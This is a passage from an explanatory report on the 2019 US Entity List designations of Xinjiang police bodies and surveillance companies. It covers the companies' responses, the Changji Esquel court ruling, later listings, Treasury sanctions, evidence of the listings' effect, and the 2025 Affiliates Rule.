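The trade negotiations probably also affected which measures came first. The Treasury did not sanction the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau until July 9, 2020, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *U.S. Sanctions Tracker*. This was nine months after the Entity List rule and almost six months after the trade deal. By then the pandemic had also soured relations with China, so the end of the negotiations may not fully explain the timing.

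This history makes Song's theory about the October announcement less convincing. Earlier in the year, the administration had treated action on Xinjiang as a threat to the trade talks, not as a way to gain an advantage in them. It may have changed its approach by October, but there is no direct evidence of that.

### The companies and their American suppliers

All eight companies opposed the listing and said the US government had offered no factual evidence, according to *Blacklisting of Chinese tech companies slammed* (Ma and Wang, 2019), an article in the state-owned China Daily.

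Hikvision said that it had spent the past year trying to address US officials' concerns, and that punishing it anyway would discourage other companies from talking to the government. In its English statement, SenseTime said it was "deeply disappointed" and promised to work with the authorities. In Chinese, on the messaging app WeChat, it "strongly" opposed the decision and urged the US government to re-examine it, according to Caixin's *Chinese Companies Protest Inclusion in U.S. Export Blacklist* (2019).

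Megvii gave the most specific defense. It pointed out that Human Rights Watch had corrected its report on the police app. It also said Xinjiang projects had brought in 1 percent of its revenue in 2018 and nothing in the first half of 2019, according to Naharnet's *China Blasts US Blacklist over Xinjiang as 'Groundless'*.

The companies were right that Commerce had published no evidence against them individually. However, Megvii's own figures confirm that it had worked in Xinjiang, and a contract that is tiny for the seller can still matter a great deal to the police. *The United States Blacklisted 28 Chinese Entities over Repression of Muslim Minorities*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites reports that iFlytek, another of the listed companies, had supplied voice identification technology to police bureaus in Xinjiang.

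Bai Ming, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, told China Daily that the listed companies bought large quantities of chips from Nvidia, Intel and other US suppliers, which would "ultimately suffer from the ban". Investors seem to have worried about smaller suppliers too. Shares in Ambarella, an American chip company, fell as much as 12 percent in after-hours trading, according to Wccftech's *U.S. Ups the Ante in the Ongoing Trade War*. Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group, accepted that suppliers would lose money but argued that they should not have been doing this business at all.

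CSIS expected the loss of American chips to "meaningfully impair" some of the Chinese companies, at least in the short term, but iFlytek said that it had developed most of its core technology in China and had backup plans. Huang Libin of China's industry ministry said on October 22 that the Entity List "cannot hurt the fundamentals of China's technological development" (Cheng 2019, *US entity list ‘cannot hurt’ Chinese tech development, Beijing says*). CSIS and Huang could both be right, since a company can struggle for a year or two while it changes suppliers.

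### What rights groups hoped for

Human Rights Watch and the Uyghur Human Rights Project, a Washington-based advocacy group, welcomed the listing. Sophie Richardson, China director at Human Rights Watch, hoped other governments would conclude that sanctions were "necessary and appropriate". She also hoped for measures that could affect how officials and companies in Xinjiang behaved. Nury Turkel, the Uyghur group's chairman, called the designation "long overdue" and said it could "potentially change the behavior of the Chinese government". Both spoke to Radio Free Asia for *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang* (2019).

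The Uyghur Human Rights Project (2019) called the listing and the visa restrictions the first concrete actions by any government over the crisis. Its director, Omer Kanat, described the US measures as "merely the first step". The group said American chips remained critical to many of the surveillance systems, and it wanted investment funds and research partners to cut their ties with the companies. The rule could restrict the supply of chips, but it did not require anyone to sell shares or end a research partnership that involved no controlled technology.

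On October 10, the chairs of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, Representative James McGovern and Senator Marco Rubio, supported both measures and asked the administration to also use the Global Magnitsky Act against Chen Quanguo and other Xinjiang officials.

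## The court challenge, later rules and evidence of effect, 2020 to 2026

None of the 28 parties listed in October 2019 appears to have challenged the rule in court. A later suit by Changji Esquel Textile, a spinning mill in Xinjiang owned by a Hong Kong clothing group, tested the rule's legal theory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the mill to the Entity List in July 2020, accusing it of using forced labor from Muslim minorities. Changji denied this and sued in July 2021.

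Twenty-five days after Changji filed its lawsuit, the End-User Review Committee decided to remove the mill from the list on certain conditions, according to the district court's opinion in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (Walton, 2021). But by late August the government still could not say when the removal would happen, and Changji went back to court. Judge Reggie Walton denied a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the listing while the case continued. Changji appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

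### Changji's argument

The dispute turned on four provisions of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), numbered here as they appear in the US Code:

- **Section 4813(a)(2)** tells the commerce secretary to keep a list of foreign persons who threaten US security and foreign policy, "pursuant to the policy" in section 4811(2)(A).
- **Section 4811(2)(A)** covers weapons proliferation, destabilizing purchases of conventional weapons, terrorism, threatening military programs and attacks on critical infrastructure.
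- **Section 4811(2)(D)** gives a separate purpose for export controls: carrying out US foreign policy, "including the protection of human rights and the promotion of democracy".
- **Section 4813(a)(16)** lets the secretary take "any other action as is necessary to carry out" the law, unless something else prohibits it.

Changji argued that Congress had tied the list to the security purposes in section 4811(2)(A). Congress mentioned human rights three paragraphs later but did not connect that paragraph to the list. On this reading, BIS could not list anyone for human rights abuses, and the October 2019 listings would also have been unlawful.

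The D.C. Circuit unanimously rejected the argument on July 19, 2022. Katsas (2022), writing for the court in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, relied on the catch-all power in section 4813(a)(16). He reasoned that protecting human rights is one of ECRA's stated purposes, so listing abusers helps carry out the law. Section 4813(a)(2) requires the secretary to list some parties but does not forbid her to list others. Changji's lawyers had also conceded at the hearing that ECRA would probably allow a separate list of human rights abusers, which left them arguing about which list BIS should have used.

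Changji fell back on several rules that courts use to interpret statutes:

- **Naming some grounds excludes the rest.** Katsas called this a weak guide to what an agency may do, because courts presume that Congress leaves open questions to the agency.
- **A specific provision overrides a general one.** This applies only when the two conflict, and the court found no conflict.
- **No provision should be redundant.** If the catch-all already allowed listings, Changji asked, why did Congress write section 4813(a)(2)? Katsas answered that one provision requires listings and the other permits them.

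Changji also argued that a pending bill to add "serious human rights abuses" to section 4811(2)(A) suggested that the existing law did not cover them. The court replied that even if the existing law already covered them, the bill would change it by making such listings mandatory.

### What the ruling leaves open

Changji's reading of the statute was reasonable, and it might have done better under ordinary judicial review. But ECRA exempts export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, under which people normally challenge federal agencies. Changji could only claim that BIS had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers, which required showing that BIS had broken a "clear and mandatory" prohibition. The court compared such claims to "a Hail Mary pass" and gave the government extra deference because the case involved foreign policy.

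The court decided only that Changji was unlikely to win, which was enough to refuse the injunction. It therefore did not have to decide whether BIS's reading was the best one. Walton had gone further and called the government's authority clear. Changji's separate claim that BIS had denied it due process was not part of the appeal.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. This would probably not have changed the result for Changji, because *ultra vires* claims face a separate and stricter limit.

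Changji complained that BIS had never published the "specific and articulable facts" that its own regulation requires. Katsas doubted that a court could hear this complaint in an *ultra vires* case, and held that it would fail anyway because judges in such cases do not review an agency's factual findings. BIS gave equally little evidence for the October 2019 listings. Under this reasoning, a company such as Megvii, which disputed the facts, would have had little hope of making BIS prove them in court.

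### Human rights enter the regulation

The court also gave a short history of the legal theory. BIS began naming human rights abuses as a ground for listing in 2012, Katsas wrote, but listed no one on that ground until October 2019. (He described the parties it listed then as "several companies", although 20 of the 28 were police bodies.)

The 2012 wording was narrower than the court's history suggests. BIS had referred to "terrorism and export control violations involving abuse of human rights", which most naturally means breaking export rules in a way that contributes to abuse. The Xinjiang listings did not depend on any export violation, so they were a bigger step than that history suggests.

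The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2023) amended section 744.11(b), effective March 28, 2023, to describe US foreign policy interests as "including the foreign policy interest of the protection of human rights throughout the world". It added the same words to the paragraph that lets BIS notify exporters individually that they need a license. It did not change the five examples of conduct that can lead to listing.

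BIS said the amendment confirmed a "longstanding position" and cited the Changji ruling in support. The new wording gives exporters and listed parties clearer notice, but an agency cannot expand its own powers by amending its regulations, so the amendment would not protect the listings if a court adopted the reading of ECRA that Changji argued for.

The same rule added the Nicaraguan National Police to the list for serious human rights abuses. BIS applied a presumption of denial to everything the Nicaraguan police might buy, without the exceptions for explosives detectors and protective goods that it had given the police in Xinjiang.

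### Later Xinjiang listings

The October 2019 listings were followed by seven more groups between June 2020 and March 2023. When Commerce announced the first of these seven groups, it called the October 2019 listings its "first tranche". The table combines BIS's rules with the Uyghur Human Rights Project's sanctions tracker.

| Date | Number added | Who they were |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2020 | 9 | The Ministry of Public Security's forensic institute and eight companies, including the facial recognition firm CloudWalk |
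| July 2020 | 11 | Nine companies accused of using forced labor, including Changji, and two genetics companies |
| December 2020 | 4 | Companies accused of enabling surveillance or abusive genetic collection, including the drone maker DJI |
| June 2021 | 5 | Four industrial companies, most of them suppliers to the solar industry, and the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps (XPCC) |
| July 2021 | 14 | Surveillance and technology companies |
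| Early March 2023 | 3 | Genetics companies in the BGI group |
| Late March 2023 | 5 | Subsidiaries of Hikvision |

Some of these additions filled gaps in the original rule. The July 2021 group included Xinjiang Lianhai Chuangzhi, the CETC subsidiary that Human Rights Watch had identified as the supplier of the police data platform. The October 2019 rule had named only three of the XPCC's city police bureaus. Listing the whole XPCC in June 2021 probably covered the others, because BIS treats the branches of a listed body as part of it.

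BIS listed the five Hikvision subsidiaries nearly three and a half years after their parent company, which shows how slowly this worked. Until then, an American supplier could have sold them ordinary goods without a license, as long as the goods were not really for Hikvision. Four of the five have addresses in counties of Hotan prefecture, in the heavily Uyghur south of Xinjiang.

One party, the Ministry of Public Security's forensic institute, has left the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Removal* (2023) removed it in November 2023, after a proposal to the committee and a review. That month Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to resume cooperation against fentanyl trafficking, which China had complained the institute's listing hindered. The removal suggests that a Chinese police body can get off the list through diplomacy, even though removal requires a unanimous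 vote.

### A wider exception for medical goods

The Bureau of Industry and Security has made one change to its license policy for the 28 entities listed in October 2019. On July 22, 2020, citing the pandemic, it began case-by-case review of license applications for items "necessary to detect, identify and treat infectious disease". It set no end date for this change and left the rest of the policy as it was.

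The earlier exceptions were mostly specific control codes. This one depends on an item's purpose, so it is harder to apply. Machines that copy and read DNA can be used to identify a virus or to build a genetic profile of a detainee. A supplier could now argue that such a machine deserves case-by-case review, although BIS could still refuse the license or attach conditions.

### The Treasury sanctions

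On July 9, 2020, the Treasury sanctioned the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau under the Global Magnitsky program, along with Chen Quanguo, Zhu Hailun and two current or former heads of the bureau, Wang Mingshan and Huo Liujun. It added the XPCC three weeks later. The Uyghur Human Rights Project also lists sanctions on Chen Mingguo, the bureau's director, in March 2021 and on Gao Qi, a former head of the Ili prefecture police, in December 2023.

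A regional Chinese police force is unlikely to keep much money in American banks, so the ban on dealings with Americans probably matters more than the asset freeze.

An export control applies to goods wherever they go, while an asset freeze mainly binds Americans and anyone acting within the United States. For example, the Treasury sanctions bar an American consultant from training the bureau's officers even if she gives them no controlled technology, but the Entity List does not. A dealer in Shanghai who sells the bureau an American-made microscope for yuan needs a license from BIS, but the Treasury's ban would not normally apply if no American person or bank is involved.

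The Treasury named only the regional bureau, whereas BIS also named the prefecture bureaus. A Treasury freeze automatically extends to any entity that a sanctioned party owns by half or more, but this test does not fit a police hierarchy well, so the Entity List remains the clearer restriction on the Kashgar police.

### Did American goods still reach the police?

In June 2021, The New York Times reported on contracts and procurement documents showing that police in Xinjiang were still buying DNA equipment made by two American companies, Thermo Fisher and Promega, from Chinese resellers. The documents did not show that either manufacturer had sold directly to those resellers. Thermo Fisher had announced in early 2019 that it would stop selling such equipment in Xinjiang.

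This is good evidence that the police could still buy the goods, but it does not establish that each sale was illegal. The manufacturers may have made some of the instruments outside the United States, with too little controlled American content for the resellers to need a license. The purchases do show the rule's main weakness, which is that BIS depends on sellers in China to obey it, even though a local dealer with no American business has little to fear from breaking it.

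In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that American companies had played a large part in designing and building China's police surveillance systems over the previous decades. Its reporters used tens of thousands of leaked emails and other records from a Chinese surveillance company, along with procurement documents and interviews. They also reported that the flow of American technology slowed considerably from 2019, after the outcry and sanctions over Xinjiang, and that Chinese companies had since built on or replaced the technology they had bought.

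The slowdown is consistent with the listing having reduced supply. But public criticism, the companies' own decisions and other US controls also discouraged supply, so nobody can say how much of the slowdown the October 2019 rule caused. BIS could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how many licenses it has granted for the 28 parties, but it treats license applications as confidential, and there appears to be no public count.

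The listed companies have mostly survived. Hikvision's annual revenue grew from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024, although its profit fell slightly over the period. SenseTime went public in Hong Kong in December 2021, after a short delay when the Treasury barred Americans from investing in it. These figures are a poor measure of the export controls' effect, since the pandemic, China's property slump and other US restrictions affected the same companies. They do show that losing American suppliers did not quickly put Hikvision out of business.

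### Police conduct

Even a complete cutoff of American goods would not have forced the police to release anyone. They could keep people detained with guards, locked doors and paper files, which require no imported technology, and they already had their data platform by 2019.

The authorities changed some of their methods. In December 2019, two months after the listing, Governor Shohrat Zakir announced that everyone in the "vocational training" centers had completed their courses. Researchers and journalists later found that some camps had closed but that many people had received long prison sentences. There is no evidence that US export controls prompted the announcement. It came two weeks after the publication of the China Cables, which had put far more public pressure on the government than the controls had.

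In its 2020, 2021 and 2023 rules, BIS repeated the accusation of repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance in nearly the same words and reported no improvement. These rules show that the US government did not believe the abuses had stopped, but they are weak evidence of how much the police had changed, because BIS was justifying new listings and not measuring the effect of old ones.

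### The Affiliates Rule

Under BIS's old standard, Entity List restrictions applied to a subsidiary, even a wholly owned one, only if BIS listed it separately. BIS changed this with the Affiliates Rule (Federal Register, 2025), effective September 29, 2025, which automatically extends the restrictions to any foreign entity in which listed parties together own at least 50 percent.

If Hikvision owned 35 percent of a software company and Dahua owned 15 percent, their shares would add up to 50 percent, so the restrictions would apply to the software company. They would also apply to any company that the software company half owned. If the owners face different license policies, the strictest one applies. An exporter who is unsure who owns a customer has to find out, apply for a license or use an exception that applies.

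BIS expected the rule to produce 170 more license applications a year under the Entity List. That seems low for such a broad measure, but many suppliers would presumably give up a sale rather than apply for a license that BIS is likely to refuse.

The rule was in force for six weeks. Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce in South Korea on October 30, 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the rule from November 10. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to January 10, 2027. Until then the old standard applies, and the restrictions do not cover unlisted subsidiaries of Hikvision and the other companies unless they act for a listed party.

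The Affiliates Rule would probably not reach the county police even if it returned, because it depends on ownership and no one owns shares in a police bureau. The Kashgar prefecture bureau directs the county bureaus below it, but control alone is not enough, according to *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, a summary of the official guidance by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. BIS did not discuss government hierarchies when it explained the ownership test. An exporter would still have to ask whether a county bureau is a branch of a listed one or a separate body.

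The rule could apply to companies that a listed police bureau owns. In Xinjiang, it would probably have the largest effect on the XPCC, which has many commercial subsidiaries.

### The 28 entries in December 2026

All 20 police bodies and all eight companies still appear to be on the Entity List, more than seven years after the rule took effect. BIS must publish any removal in the Federal Register, and there is no sign that it has removed any of them. The license policy BIS set for them in July 2020 still appears to apply.

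The Uyghur Human Rights Project's tracker, last updated in July 2025, shows 74 Xinjiang-related parties on the list, of which 53 are companies and 21 are government agencies. That total seems to include the forensic institute that BIS removed in 2023, and it omits the five Hikvision subsidiaries that BIS added the same year. Adjusting for both gives 78 parties, and the original 28 are a little over a third of them.
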